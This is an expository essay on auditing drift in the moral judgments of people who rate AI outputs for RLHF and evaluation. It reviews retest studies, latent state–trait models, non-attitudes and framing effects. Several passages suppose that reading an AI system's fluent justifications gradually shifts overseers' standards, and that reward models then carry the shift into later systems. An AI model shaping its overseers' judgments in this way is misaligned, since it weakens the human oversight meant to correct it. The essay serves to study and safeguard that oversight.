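# How much must human overseers' moral judgments change before an audit can call it drift?

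## What the audit has to tell apart

Developers of AI systems rely on people to judge which behaviour is acceptable. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a widely used way of fitting a language model to human wishes, people compare or rate the model's answers. The developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict these judgments, then trains the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. People also rate answers when developers test a finished system or probe it for harmful behaviour. An overseer is anyone whose judgments developers use to evaluate, correct or train an AI system. This work may change the overseer's own moral judgments. An audit can look for such a change by giving the overseer the same cases again at a later session, but the results are hard to interpret because people also change their answers for other reasons.

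Suppose that in March an overseer reads a user's question about which objects the academic literature most often records in self-harm incidents, together with an AI system's full and accurate answer, and marks the answer unacceptable. In June she sees the same question and answer and marks the answer acceptable. *PluriHarms* (2026), for which Li, Mire and colleagues asked 100 people to rate the harmfulness of 150 prompts, gives this question as an example of a prompt that divided the raters.

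### Five explanations for one changed answer

An overseer who changes her answer to a case may still be following the same strategy. The case may be so close for her that she could answer either way on any day. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people in up to ten sessions which of two patients should get the only available kidney. From each person's choices they estimated how much weight that person gave to features such as years of life gained or time on the waiting list, and added up the weights to get a score for each patient. On controversial cases, the closer the two scores were, the more often the person switched (a rank correlation of 0.54 between the gap and the stability of the choice).

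She may instead have been tired in March, or upset about something. A session effect is a temporary influence like this that shifts all her answers in one sitting together. In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) gave people the same moral dilemmas about a week apart. The possible influences they list from earlier experiments include tiredness, alcohol and a smelly bin next to the computer, but they cite contrary findings for all three and tested none of them.

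She may also have come to read the words on the form differently. Suppose she took "acceptable" to mean "a good answer" in March and "not dangerous" in June, while her view of the answer itself stayed the same. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that much RLHF data may not record real preferences, and they describe this problem between people: one rater takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean emotionally supportive. A rater who keeps to one reading will look consistent, but an overseer who switches readings between sessions will look as if her morals had changed. She might also start using the ends of a numerical scale more freely without changing her views. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong looked for a general move towards the extremes, which they would have taken as a sign of growing confidence. Among the changes that stayed on one side of the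 midpoint, 45% moved towards the extremes, about what chance would give.

She may have thought it over, or a colleague may have pointed out that nurses and worried parents ask this question too. An audit shouldn't treat either as a fault, but reflection and discussion seem to explain only a minority of short-term changes. In the study by Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong, about 17% of the rating changes between the first two sessions came from participants who reported changing their minds after reflection or discussion. Such self-reports are weak evidence, as Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong admit, and people have more time to think in three months than in one week.

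Finally, the AI system may have changed her judgment. Between March and June she has read several thousand of its answers, many with fluent justifications, and frankness she once found reckless may now seem normal to her. This explanation overlaps with the reasoned change of mind, because the system's justification might have been a good argument. Drift here means a lasting change in one direction in how an overseer judges the same cases, whatever its cause and whether or not it is an improvement. It covers both explanations, so an auditor who finds drift still has to determine its cause.

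### Why a slow change matters

One odd verdict from one overseer does little damage, since other people usually rate similar answers and can outvote her. A slow shift that many overseers share can do more. If they all become more permissive, for example, they will still agree with each other as much as before, so measuring agreement between raters, the usual check on rating quality, won't detect the change. The reward model then learns the new standard, and the next AI system learns it from the reward model. If reading the system's answers caused the shift, the overseers will now be reading answers from a system trained to the new standard.

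There is some evidence that models predict people's moral judgments less accurately when those judgments change. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) gave 404 people choices about kidney allocation over three to five sessions and trained models to predict each person's choices. For people whose answers and apparent way of deciding both changed a lot, one type of model had an error rate 16 percentage points higher than for the stable group. In three of four tests, predictions for these people also got worse as the time between the training session and the predicted choices increased. The researchers conclude that whether an AI system should follow a person's earlier preference, the later one or neither depends on why the person changed.

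Human ratings may matter less as developers turn to synthetic feedback and to tasks with checkable answers. Ghafouri and colleagues leave that possibility open but note that human preferences remain central in safety training and evaluation. A shift in raters' standards would do the most harm in those two areas.

### Judgments and the values behind them

A judgment is a verdict on a particular case, such as that a certain answer to a question is unacceptable. Values are the more general commitments behind the verdict, such as concern for people at risk and respect for a reader's right to information. Either can change without the other. If the overseer learns that every medical library holds the information in the answer, her verdict may change even though she cares about the same things as much as before. Her concern for people at risk could also weaken a good deal without changing her verdict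 on a request for help in poisoning someone, because that case is so far from borderline.

Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong test the link between values and judgments by checking whether judgments are stable. If values guide judgments in a stable way, people should at least give the same verdict on *exactly the same* case. When they do not, that counts against the idea that values provide such guidance. But this is an inference from judgments to values, and an auditor who gives an overseer repeat cases sees only the judgments.

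It is hard to tell from people's answers alone why their judgments changed. Keswani and colleagues found that some participants came to rely on fewer features of the patients as the sessions went on. Mental fatigue could explain this, but participants may instead have worked out through practice what mattered to them and dropped the rest. The choices fit both explanations, and the researchers conclude that future studies have to collect people's reasons as well.

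### A three-part model of an answer

A simple model keeps the explanations in order:

*observed answer = lasting disposition + session effect + fluctuation on the single case*

The lasting disposition is how the overseer tends to judge this case across occasions. The session effect is common to everything she judges in one sitting. The fluctuation is specific to one case on one occasion, for example because a phrase catches her eye or a consideration happens to come to mind.

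In an invented example, the terms are on a scale from 0 to 100, and the overseer marks an answer unacceptable if their total is above 50. Her disposition towards the self-harm answer is 55. In March a bad mood adds 3 points and the fluctuation adds 2, so the total is 60 and she rejects the answer. In June a good mood subtracts 4 and the fluctuation subtracts 3, so the total is 48 and she accepts it, though her disposition has not changed. If her disposition had been 90, the same influences would not have changed her verdict. If her disposition had fallen from 55 to 45, with no mood or fluctuation in either month, the auditor would have seen the same two verdicts.

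Psychologists call this way of dividing a score latent state–trait theory. *Making Multimethod Latent State–Trait Models for Random and Fixed Situations Accessible* (Tinhof and Mayer, 2025) divides a score into a trait that is stable across occasions, a deviation specific to the occasion, and measurement error. The trait may also change over a longer period, so *Using Multigroup-Multiphase Latent State-Trait Models to Study Treatment-Induced Changes*, which applies the theory to smokers' moods, attributes variation in a person's scores over time to long-term trait change, short-term effects of the situation, and random error.

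Drift here means a change in the lasting disposition. The noise floor is the amount of change that session effects and fluctuations produce between sessions when the disposition stays the same. Fluctuations on separate cases tend to cancel, so an auditor can reduce their effect by using more cases. A session effect pushes the answers to all the cases in the same direction, so adding cases does not remove it. With only two sessions, the auditor cannot tell from the answers whether the overseer's disposition changed or she was having an unusual day, and needs more sessions to separate the two.

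If an overseer's reading of the word "acceptable" on the form changes for good, the model includes that change in the lasting disposition along with real changes of moral view, and no later calculation can separate them. The timing of sessions can cause a similar problem. Tinhof and Mayer warn that when situations differ systematically between occasions, the occasion-specific part mixes the effect of the situation with the effect of time. An auditor would mix the two effects by holding every March session in the morning and every June session after a full day's work.

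### Answers without a settled opinion behind them

So far the model assumes that the overseer has a disposition towards each case, but she may not. A non-attitude is an answer that a person gives without holding any opinion on the matter, perhaps to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. The idea goes back to the political scientist Philip Converse, who found in 1964 that people's answers on several political issues correlated only weakly over time. A constructed preference is an answer that a person puts together on the spot from whatever considerations stand out. It gives some information about what the person cares about, but different considerations may stand out next time.

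Ghafouri and colleagues looked for non-attitudes and constructed preferences in PRISM, a data set in which some people had rated the same AI answer to the same prompt more than once. One person gave a chatbot's reply to "Hello" a score of 10, then 50, then 100. Another scored a neutral reply to the question of whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 one time and 54 another. The reply can be read as balanced or evasive, and the researchers think the rater read it each way once. They classed 57% of 44 such inconsistencies as non-attitudes and 32% as constructed preferences. A pair of ratings had to differ by at least 15 points to count as inconsistent, so these percentages don't describe all repeated ratings. The classification also depends on the researchers' own view of what someone could plausibly have an opinion about.

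If an overseer has no opinion on a case and accepts or rejects the answer at random, her judgments on two occasions will disagree half the time. If she has a real but weak leaning and would reject the answer three times out of four, they will disagree 37.5% of the time (2 × 0.75 × 0.25), even without drift. Both kinds of case raise the audit's noise floor. They may also be the cases where overseers are easiest to influence, since an AI system doesn't have to overturn an existing opinion when the overseer has none, but this is a conjecture.

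Ghafouri and colleagues removed the more inconsistent annotators (people who label data for AI training) from the ratings that Li and colleagues had collected. They report that this flipped the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts and shifted mean ratings by 13.2 points out of 100.

The figure is based on how widely each person's ratings spread across prompts on one theme, such as privacy, compared with the spread across random sets of prompts that the same person had rated. It does not measure how often people contradict themselves on a repeated case, because each person in this data set rated each prompt once. Someone who gives a mild privacy question 10 and a grave one 90 may be judging consistently by severity. The authors then split the annotators at the median and repeatedly drew five of them per prompt to form a majority. Verdicts flipped for 17 prompts when they drew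 only from the consistent half and for 11 when they drew only from the inconsistent half. The headline figure seems to add these together to get 28 of 150, or 18.7%, but filtering out the inconsistent half would account for only about 11%. The 13.2 points are also the gap between the halves, and dropping one half moves the overall mean about half as far.

Some flips would also happen with any small sample of raters, because Li and colleagues deliberately chose a large share of borderline prompts. Despite these caveats, it still matters that the annotators who were less consistent by this measure were also clearly more permissive.

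### Measurement error or a feature of moral judgment

Researchers disagree about why people's moral judgments look unstable in studies. One explanation is that people have settled moral views and the studies measure them badly. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong acknowledge that participants may not take a hypothetical dilemma seriously, and that their real-life judgments might hold steady from week to week. The other explanation is that moral judgment itself is unstable. Ghafouri and colleagues lean towards this one, and write that in many domains people have no preference until someone asks the question.

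The evidence counts against plain carelessness. In the larger kidney study by Boerstler and colleagues, participants had to confirm each choice, and they went back to change it in under 2% of the trials on repeated cases. On controversial cases, they also took longer over answers that departed from their usual choice (about 11 to 14 seconds on average, compared with 9 to 10). People clicking at random would be unlikely to slow down for close calls. This does not decide between the two readings, because a person with a settled view would also hesitate over a close call. The participants were also laypeople with nothing at stake, so people who oversee AI systems professionally may or may not be more consistent.

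An auditor can use the three-part model on either reading. If instability is measurement error, better questions and more attentive overseers should lower the noise floor, and the auditor can average out what remains. If it is a feature of moral judgment, some of the noise will remain however good the questions are. An overseer's lasting disposition is then a tendency, such as rejecting an answer three times in four, and drift might be a fall to two times in four, which a single pair of answers could not reveal.

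The two readings also differ on what to do with unstable overseers. Dropping them seems sensible if their answers are mostly error. But if they tend to be more permissive, as in the data of Ghafouri and colleagues, an auditor who drops them between March and June will find that the team has become stricter even if no member has changed her mind.

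## How often people contradict themselves on the same moral question

Researchers ask people the same moral question twice to see how much their judgments change when nobody is trying to change them. In Study 1a of their paper, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong gave 288 people in the US and UK six sacrificial dilemmas, then repeated them six to eight days later. In each dilemma, a character could save several people only by causing one person's death. In one, a runaway railroad car will kill five people unless the character pushes a large man off a footbridge into its path. In another, a surgeon could kill one patient and use his organs to save five. Participants answered on a seven-point scale from "Definitely should do it" to "Definitely should not do it", with "Neither" in the middle. The researchers changed the characters' names between sessions to make the stories harder to recognise.

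About half of the ratings (49%) changed within a week. Slightly under half of these changes left the participant on the same side of the question. Reversals from "should" to "should not" or the other way made up 14% of all ratings, and moves onto or off "Neither" made up roughly another 11%. An auditor would therefore find that one answer in seven had changed if only reversals count, and one in four if "Neither" counts as a separate verdict.

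The average reversal was 3.56 points, more than half the length of the scale. The smallest possible reversal is two points, from 3 to 5. Many participants must therefore have held fairly definite but opposite views in the two sessions, rather than staying near the middle of the scale.

The reversals were also spread widely across people. Over the six dilemmas, 46% of participants never reversed, 33% reversed once, 16% twice and about 5% three or four times. If every participant had a 14% chance of reversing on each dilemma, arithmetic on the published figures gives expected shares of about 40%, 40%, 16% and 4%, which are fairly close to the actual ones. So a few erratic people can't account for most of the instability. About one participant in five reversed at least two of six verdicts within a week, so an auditor shouldn't treat the same behavior in an overseer as evidence of drift.

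### What a correlation leaves out

Psychologists more often report stability as a test-retest correlation, the correlation between people's answers on two occasions. A correlation of 1 means that people's relative positions did not change. In Study 1a, the correlation ranged from 0.55 to 0.74 across the six dilemmas, with an average of 0.66. Helzer, Fleeson and colleagues (2017) also found 0.66 in the only earlier direct study of the question, and Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong describe their result as a replication.

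The two figures match, but they are not directly comparable because they measure different things. Helzer and colleagues asked for yes-or-no answers to five dilemmas, averaged each person's answers, and correlated the averages from sessions at least eight days apart. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong calculated a correlation for each dilemma and then averaged the correlations. Averaging a person's answers first cancels some of the fluctuation on single cases, so the same 0.66 would normally mean that single answers were noisier in the earlier study. The cruder yes-or-no format may also have lowered its correlation.

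Textbooks on psychological testing often treat a correlation above 0.70 as adequate. For an auditor who cares about verdicts, this is a lenient standard. Suppose that ratings follow a bell-shaped distribution in each session and that the case divides people evenly. The share of people who land on opposite sides in the two sessions is then

*share reversing = arccos(r) / π*

where *r* is the test-retest correlation. At 0.70 this gives 25%, and at 0.66 it gives 27%. Real reversal rates are lower when most people stand well to one side of a case, and this probably helps to explain why Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong observed only 14%.

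The same correlation can therefore occur with very different reversal rates, and the two measures can rank cases in different orders. The surgeon dilemma had the fewest reversals of the six (8%) and the fewest changes of any kind (30%), yet its correlation of 0.61 was the second lowest, probably because most participants gave similar answers to it. The correlation depends on participants keeping their positions relative to one another, so when their answers hardly differ, a few changes can lower it.

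The more serious problem for an auditor is that a test-retest correlation, like a measure of agreement between raters, does not detect a shift that everyone shares. If every overseer became one point more permissive on every case, the correlation could still be 1.

Correlations for moral questionnaires help show whether judgments about sacrificial dilemmas are unusually unstable. They might be, because the dilemmas are designed to be difficult. In *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time*, Rehren (2020) started from this hypothesis and compared the dilemmas with two questionnaires made up of general statements. The Moral Foundations Questionnaire asks people how far they agree with statements such as "One of the worst things a person could do is hurt a defenseless animal", and gives scores for harm, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. The Morality-as-Cooperation Questionnaire does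 something similar for seven areas, including family, fairness and property. Rehren took some of the correlations from Graham and colleagues (2011) and Curry and colleagues (2019), and calculated others from a data set published by Hatemi and colleagues (2019).

Two further questionnaires measure more specific attitudes. *Moral expansiveness short form* (Crimston, Hornsey and colleagues, 2018) presents a short measure of how widely people extend moral concern, which asks how much concern ten entities deserve, including a family member, a murderer, a dolphin and an apple tree. *Moralized Rationality* (Ståhl, Zaal and Skitka, 2016) measures how far people regard it as a moral duty to base beliefs on logic and evidence.

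| Questions | Data from | People | Time between sessions | Correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moral Foundations (five scores) | Graham and colleagues | 123 | 37 days | 0.68 to 0.82 | lowest score 0.57–0.76, highest 0.75–0.87 |
| Moral Foundations (five scores) | Curry and colleagues | 137 | 1 month | 0.46 to 0.75 | lowest 0.32–0.58, highest 0.67–0.82 |
| Moral Foundations (items, averaged) | Hatemi and colleagues | 127 | 1 year | 0.73 to 0.83 | lowest 0.66–0.78, highest 0.79–0.87 |
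| Moral Foundations (items, averaged) | Hatemi and colleagues | 127 | 2.5 years | 0.68 to 0.73 | lowest 0.60–0.74, highest 0.66–0.78 |
| Morality-as-Cooperation (seven scores) | Curry and colleagues | 137 | 1 month | 0.66 to 0.87 | lowest 0.55–0.75, highest 0.82–0.91 |
| Moral expansiveness, short form | Crimston and colleagues | 307 | 5 weeks | 0.61 | 0.53–0.68 |
| Moralized rationality | Ståhl and colleagues | 196 | 2 to 4 months | 0.77 | 0.71–0.82 |
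| Six sacrificial dilemmas | Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong | 288 | 6–8 days | 0.66 | 0.58–0.72 |

The 95% interval is the range of correlations that fits the data reasonably well, given the number of people. The intervals for the Hatemi data and the dilemmas are published. The others come from applying the standard formula (Fisher's transformation) to the published correlations and sample sizes.

The dilemma results don't stand out among these studies, and Rehren concludes that his hypothesis failed. The comparison is loose because the studies differ in their answer scales, participants and timing, but it gives no reason to dismiss the dilemma results as a product of strange stories.

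The variation in these figures for a single questionnaire matters more to an auditor. Graham and colleagues found a reliability of 0.68 for fairness scores on the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, while Curry and colleagues found 0.46 with about the same gap between tests. The first sample was students with an average age of 20, and the second had an average age of 53. Whether or not age explains the difference, an auditor can't assume that a published reliability for a set of moral questions will hold for a new group of people.

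### A week compared with a year

The audit in the running example takes place in March and June, but most of the evidence on single verdicts covers a week or two. If ordinary change accumulated steadily, a noise floor measured over one week would be far too low for an audit spanning three months.

The Hatemi data suggest that reversals become more common only slowly, if at all, as time passes. Rehren found that people reversed their answers to 10–15% of the individual statements in the Moral Foundations Questionnaire after one year, depending on the foundation, and to 13–20% after two and a half years. These rates are about the same as the 14% for the sacrificial dilemmas after a week. Ståhl and colleagues likewise found no loss of stability with time. The correlation was 0.79 for people retested after about four months and 0.75 for those retested after two.

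If this holds generally, most of the contradictions an auditor sees after three months would also have appeared after one week, and a short retest would give a usable first estimate of the noise floor. But the one-week and one-year figures come from different people answering different questions. Agreement with a general statement about hurting animals may be more stable than a verdict on a particular dilemma. If so, the longer interval did add contradictions, but the difference in question type offset them.

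Some evidence also suggests that change builds up within days. Keswani and colleagues fitted a separate statistical model to each participant's choices in each session and found that agreement between the models fell slightly as the time between sessions increased (a rank correlation of −0.12 between time and agreement). A study that gave one group the same cases after a week, three months and a year would be a much better guide than any of these comparisons.

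### Choosing between kidney patients

Two sessions can show that a person's answers differ, but they reveal little about how that person tends to answer a particular case. Boerstler and colleagues gathered more evidence by holding up to ten sessions in two weeks. In each session of their larger experiment, Study Two, participants saw 60 pairs of patients, who could differ in five features, and chose one patient from each pair. Six of the pairs, three meant to be uncontroversial and three meant to be controversial, came up twice in every session. To make the repetition harder to notice, the researchers swapped the patients between left and right and shuffled the order of the features.

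For the 52 people in the analysis, average stability was 99.0–99.6% on the uncontroversial pairs and 85.8–87.9% on the controversial ones. In Study One, a smaller experiment with 19 people in the analysis, stability was similar on the uncontroversial pairs and 90–95% on the three pairs meant to be controversial. Only one of those three divided participants enough to count as controversial, and it was the least stable.

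Stability here is the share of a person's answers that match her own more frequent choice. Someone who picks Patient A in 17 of 20 presentations has a stability of 85%. A stability of 86% therefore doesn't mean that people contradict themselves 14% of the time, though the paper's abstract suggests that reading when it gives the fraction of times participants "changed their responses" as around 10–18% (the discussion section has 10–15%). An auditor with two sessions doesn't know which choice is the usual one and sees only whether the two answers agree.

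To convert one measure into the other, use the same calculation as for the overseer who rejects an answer three times out of four. With a stability of 86%, two of a person's answers taken at random disagree in

*2 × 0.86 × 0.14 = 24%*

of cases, if everyone is equally stable. They aren't, and the differences between people bring the figure down. To allow for them, subtract twice the variance of stability between people:

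*disagreement = 2m(1 − m) − 2s²*

where *m* is the average stability and *s* its standard deviation. For the controversial pairs, *s* was about 0.14, so the correction is about 4 percentage points and the result about 20%. Done separately for the three pairs, the calculation gives 20%, 19% and 17%. These conversions are arithmetic on the published figures, not results that Boerstler and colleagues report. They put the hard kidney choices slightly above the sacrificial dilemmas. An auditor who took 14% as the expected rate of disagreement would mistake part of the ordinary noise for a change in the overseer.

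Stability scores can also be misleading. They measure how often a person made their more frequent choice, so they can't fall below 50%, and someone who answers by flipping a coin will usually score higher than that by luck. That person's expected score is about 59% over 20 presentations and about 66% over six.

This matters when comparing the results with those of Keswani and colleagues, who used the same measure with fewer answers per person. Their 404 participants saw each of six repeated pairs six to ten times, with an average of about 45 hours between sessions. Average instability ranged from 6% to 20% depending on the pair. If all participants were alike, two random answers from the same person on the same pair would disagree roughly 11–32% of the time. These figures are only a rough guide, because differences between people would lower them and the small number of answers per person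 would raise them somewhat. Still, the top of the range suggests that contradictions on the hardest pairs were at least as common in this much larger sample.

The longer series of answers also shows how much people differ. Only five of the 52 participants in Boerstler and colleagues' Study Two gave the same answer every time on all six repeated pairs. On each controversial pair, though, 15 to 23 people always gave the same answer, while three or four split their answers almost evenly. (The appendix table with these counts covers 55 people; the paper doesn't explain why.) A single noise floor for a whole team would therefore be too high for some overseers and too low for others.

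Boerstler and colleagues also fitted a separate model to each person's choices in each session, then compared the models' predictions for every possible pair of patients. Models from two sessions of the same person agreed on about 80% of pairs on average, and models of two different people agreed on 73%. This comparison looks more alarming because, taken at face value, it means that people agree with their earlier selves hardly more than with a stranger.

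The gap is probably larger than that. Sixty choices aren't enough to determine how someone decides. When the researchers simulated a chooser who always followed a fixed rule, the models fitted to separate sessions agreed on only 89% of pairs, so a good part of the apparent self-contradiction comes from the fitting. The models for comparing different people also had an advantage, since each drew on all of a person's sessions instead of one. To measure how often an overseer contradicts herself, an auditor would do better to use repeat cases than models of this kind.

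### Repeat judgments of AI output

None of these participants judged an AI system's answers, but *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) includes a small retest of people who did. The paper is mainly about whether people like a chatbot's answers better when it can draw on stored facts about them. Each participant compared pairs of answers to questions from their own chat history. Ten came back after three days and judged the same pairs again, without seeing their earlier choices.

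Participants preferred the same answer both times in 51 of 75 comparisons (68%). At most 32% were reversals, because the form also offered "about the same", and some participants may have switched to that option instead. Those who had at first called one answer "much" better repeated their choice in 34 of 46 comparisons (74%), compared with 17 of 29 (59%) for those who had called it "slightly" better. The researchers considered the slight preferences too inconsistent and left them out when they tested their models.

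There were so few comparisons that the 95% interval around 68% runs from about 57% to 77%, and it should be wider still because each person contributed several. The gap between strong and slight preferences could easily be chance. The judgments also concerned which answer a person would rather receive, which is mostly a question of taste and usefulness. Still, comparing answers is closer to an overseer's task than choosing between two kidney patients described by five numbers. The answers are long, and a reader may notice different things in them on different days. If that makes verdicts less stable, the kidney studies understate the noise in real oversight.

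Put on the common scale of two answers to the same question, the results look like this:

| What people judged | Time between answers | Answers on opposite sides |
|---|---|---|
| Uncontroversial kidney pairs (Boerstler and colleagues, converted) | up to 2 weeks | 1–2% |
| General moral statements (Rehren, from the Hatemi data) | 1 year | 10–15% |
| Sacrificial dilemmas (Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong) | 6–8 days | 14% (8–20% by dilemma) |
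| Controversial kidney pairs (Boerstler and colleagues, converted) | up to 2 weeks | 17–20% |
| Kidney pairs of mixed difficulty (Keswani and colleagues, roughly converted) | up to 2 weeks | 11–32% |
| Chatbot answers (*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*) | 3 days | at most 32% |

### Easy cases and hard cases

The largest differences in the table come from the choice of cases. Two answers from the same person to the same kidney pair differ about one time in a hundred when the pair is uncontroversial and nearly one time in five when it is controversial, even though the same people answered both kinds of pair in the same sessions.

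Stability depends mainly on whether the considerations favour opposite answers about equally strongly, not just on how many there are. In Boerstler and colleagues' Study Two, the patients differed in all five features in every controversial pair, but they also did in one uncontroversial pair, which had a stability of 99%. Keswani and colleagues varied the balance between features in their cases. In the easiest pairs, one feature favoured one patient and seven favoured the other. In the harder pairs, either two features favoured each patient and the rest were equal, or four favoured each. Stability was clearly lower in both harder groups.

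Keswani and colleagues also found that people whose choices reflected more features of the patients were less stable. An overseer who weighs the asker's likely purpose against the danger will sometimes judge the same answer differently, while one who rejects every answer that mentions a weapon will be perfectly consistent. So a low noise floor makes an overseer easier to audit, but it doesn't show that she judges well.

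An auditor has to decide which kind of case to repeat. Take the invented scale from the three-part model again, on which an overseer rejects an AI system's answer whenever the total is above 50. Suppose that session effects and fluctuations together have a standard deviation of 10 points, and that her lasting disposition then drifts 10 points towards acceptance on every case. If the noise follows a bell curve and is independent between sessions, this is what happens to four cases:

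| Disposition before the drift | Chance of rejection before | Disagreement between two answers without drift | Fall in chance of rejection after the drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55 | 69% | 43% | 38 points |
| 65 | 93% | 12% | 24 points |
| 75 | 99% | 1% | 6 points |
| 90 | almost 100% | almost none | 0.1 points |

With cases like the last one, the auditor would find the overseer perfectly steady in both March and June and would miss the drift. Easy cases reveal only large changes, but the few changes that do appear are much harder to attribute to chance. If an overseer reversed five of 100 verdicts that normally reverse one time in a hundred, chance would be a poor explanation, whereas five reversals in 100 contested cases would be remarkably few.

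With cases at 55, even a modest drift changes many verdicts, but the auditor has to distinguish it from the reversals that occur anyway on 43% of cases. Hard cases are still worth including because, as Boerstler and colleagues point out in connection with training AI systems, the answers to them are the most informative about where a person draws the line, though also the least stable.

The case at 65 looks like a good compromise. It keeps nearly two-thirds of the movement of the hardest case with less than a third of its noise. But it works only when the overseer becomes more lenient. If she became 10 points stricter, her chance of rejecting this answer would go from 93% to 99%, a change of just 6 percentage points. An auditor who doesn't know which way overseers might drift therefore needs both cases they usually reject and cases they usually accept, with some real doubt about each.

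Close calls take some work to find, because a pair that is close for one person may be obvious to another. Disagreement between people is a rough guide. Keswani and colleagues used a pilot study with 67 people to choose pairs to repeat, covering a wide range of agreement, and in the main study individuals gave less stable answers on the pairs that divided people more. An auditor can therefore use disagreement to identify cases where a team's answers are likely to be noisy, but needs several answers from a particular overseer to know which cases are close calls for her.

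### From study participants to trained overseers

Nearly all of these figures come from laypeople who judged invented cases for a small payment. Professional overseers may be more consistent because they usually work from written guidelines, get practice, and make judgments that have some real effect, though any single rating among thousands has very little. Boerstler and colleagues and Keswani and colleagues both warn that doctors might answer differently from their participants, but neither group tested any doctors.

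Guidelines probably reduce self-contradiction least in the cases where an auditor most needs them to. A rule that settles a case makes it easy, and laypeople already rarely contradicted themselves on easy cases. The rules leave the contested cases to judgment, and on those a trained overseer may be about as inconsistent as anyone else. Retesting working overseers could check this conjecture.

Expertise in ethics doesn't seem to reliably prevent self-contradiction either. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong cite several experiments in which morally irrelevant influences that affect laypeople also affected professional philosophers. Those experiments did not measure how often philosophers contradict themselves over time, so they only indirectly support the suspicion that experts are unstable too. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong leave open whether experts contradict themselves less often.

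The way researchers selected their participants, however, suggests that overseers' answers will be noisier in practice. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong recruited 461 people and analysed 288, after removing those who failed an attention check or didn't return. Boerstler and colleagues kept 52 of 82 in Study Two. Keswani and colleagues started with 1,410 people and based their results on the 404 who gave valid answers in at least three sessions. The people who remained were presumably more attentive and conscientious than the rest. An auditor may not be able to discard the sessions in which an overseer was distracted, because the developer has already used the ratings from those days.

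For contested yes-or-no cases, 10–20% disagreement between two sessions is a reasonable guess for planning an audit, though the small study of chatbot answers is a reason to allow for more. That guess shouldn't be used as the noise floor, because an auditor who assumes 15% will mistake ordinary inconsistency for drift if the team's real rate is 30%, and can dismiss a real shift as noise if the real rate is 5%. It is safer to measure the noise floor by giving the team's own overseers the same cases twice within a week or so, before comparing anything across months.

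## Keeping wording, order and answer format the same

Changing a case's wording, the case shown just before it or the answer format can change an overseer's verdict even when her view of the case hasn't changed. A retest therefore measures her ordinary inconsistency only if all three stay the same, and some of them are hard to keep the same.

### One choice in two wordings

In 1981 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two programs against a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. Some participants read that Program A would save 200 people, while Program B had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving no one. Others read equivalent descriptions in terms of deaths, in which 400 people would die under the first program, while the second had a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. The certain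 option was chosen by 72% of those who read about lives saved but only 22% of those who read about deaths. Psychologists call this a framing effect, meaning that the way a case is presented changes people's answers even though nothing morally relevant has changed.

*Valence framing effects on moral judgments* (McDonald, Graves and colleagues, 2021) pooled 146 experiments from 109 articles, with 49,564 participants, that compared a positive description of a moral choice with an equivalent negative one. In experiments that gave each wording to a different group, the average effect was 0.50 standard deviations (95% interval 0.44–0.57). If a case divides people evenly and their leanings follow a bell curve, that corresponds to about 60% choosing an option under one wording and 40% under the other.

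The published average is probably too high. McDonald and colleagues found that small studies tended to report larger effects and that suspiciously many results fell right at the usual threshold for statistical significance. Both patterns suggest that studies with weak results often went unpublished. When the researchers added 93 hypothetical missing results to make the distribution symmetrical, the average fell to 0.22, or about 54% against 46% on the same evenly divided case. This correction is a guess about unseen studies, so the true average could be some way from 0.22.

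The effects also varied a lot. McDonald and colleagues estimate that about 80% of the variation between results came from something other than sampling error. Their estimate of the spread implies that the true effects in different experiments had a standard deviation of about 0.3, so the uncorrected effects would mostly lie between roughly −0.1 and 1.1. An auditor who has changed the wording of a form therefore can't correct for the change by subtracting the average effect.

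About 85% of the results in the group comparisons used the disease problem or a variation on it. Scenarios without a risk to human life gave a similar average (0.43, against 0.51 for the others), but only 25 results came from them, so their average is only a rough guide when an overseer is judging whether a chatbot was too frank.

### How many people change their answers

The gap between 72% and 22% doesn't show how many individuals would change their answer if they saw both wordings. Suppose that a share *p* of one group chooses an option and a share *q* of the other group does. If the groups are alike, the share of people who would answer differently under the two wordings lies between

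*|p − q|* and *the smaller of p + q and 2 − p − q*.

The share of people who change their answer to the disease problem could be anywhere from 50% to 94%. It is 50% if everyone who changes moves in the same direction, and higher if some people move the other way, because opposite changes offset each other in the group figures.

McDonald and colleagues criticise an earlier meta-analysis by Demaree-Cotton (2016) for treating the gap between groups as the share of people whose judgments depend on the wording. Demaree-Cotton concluded from this gap that about 80% of judgments don't change. But if 60% of people choose an option under one wording and 40% under the other, the 20-point gap could mean that 20% of people change their judgment, or that everyone does. An average also can't show whether wording affects a few people strongly or most people slightly.

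The remedy is to give both wordings to the same people. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2021), in *Moral framing effects within subjects*, did this for four types of framing and concluded that their results strengthen the evidence against the reliability of some moral judgments. They say all earlier work compared groups, but McDonald and colleagues found 19 articles with within-person results, where the average effect was 0.67. This figure isn't directly comparable with 0.50, because it is calculated by dividing by the spread of people's changes instead of the spread of their answers. If answers to the two wordings correlated at 0.66, as answers to the repeated sacrificial dilemmas did, 0.67 would convert to about 0.55.

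Some people change their answers on a retest even when the wording stays the same, as the 14% reversal rate for the sacrificial dilemmas shows. If 25% reversed after a rewording, an auditor could attribute only the excess over the ordinary rate to the new wording. To measure that excess, she needs a comparison group that sees the original wording twice.

### A study in which wording hardly mattered

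Many changes of wording affect moral judgments much less than the switch from lives saved to lives lost. In *Wording effects in moral judgments*, O'Hara, Sinnott-Armstrong and Sinnott-Armstrong (2010) gave 740 people 15 short stories, including trolley problems, lies, drunk driving and incest. Each participant said how far they agreed that the behaviour was "wrong", "inappropriate", "forbidden" or "blameworthy", and half of them saw the word "morally" in front. On a nine-point scale, average disapproval ranged from 5.45 for "blameworthy" to 5.81 for "wrong". Adding "morally" lowered it by 0.19.

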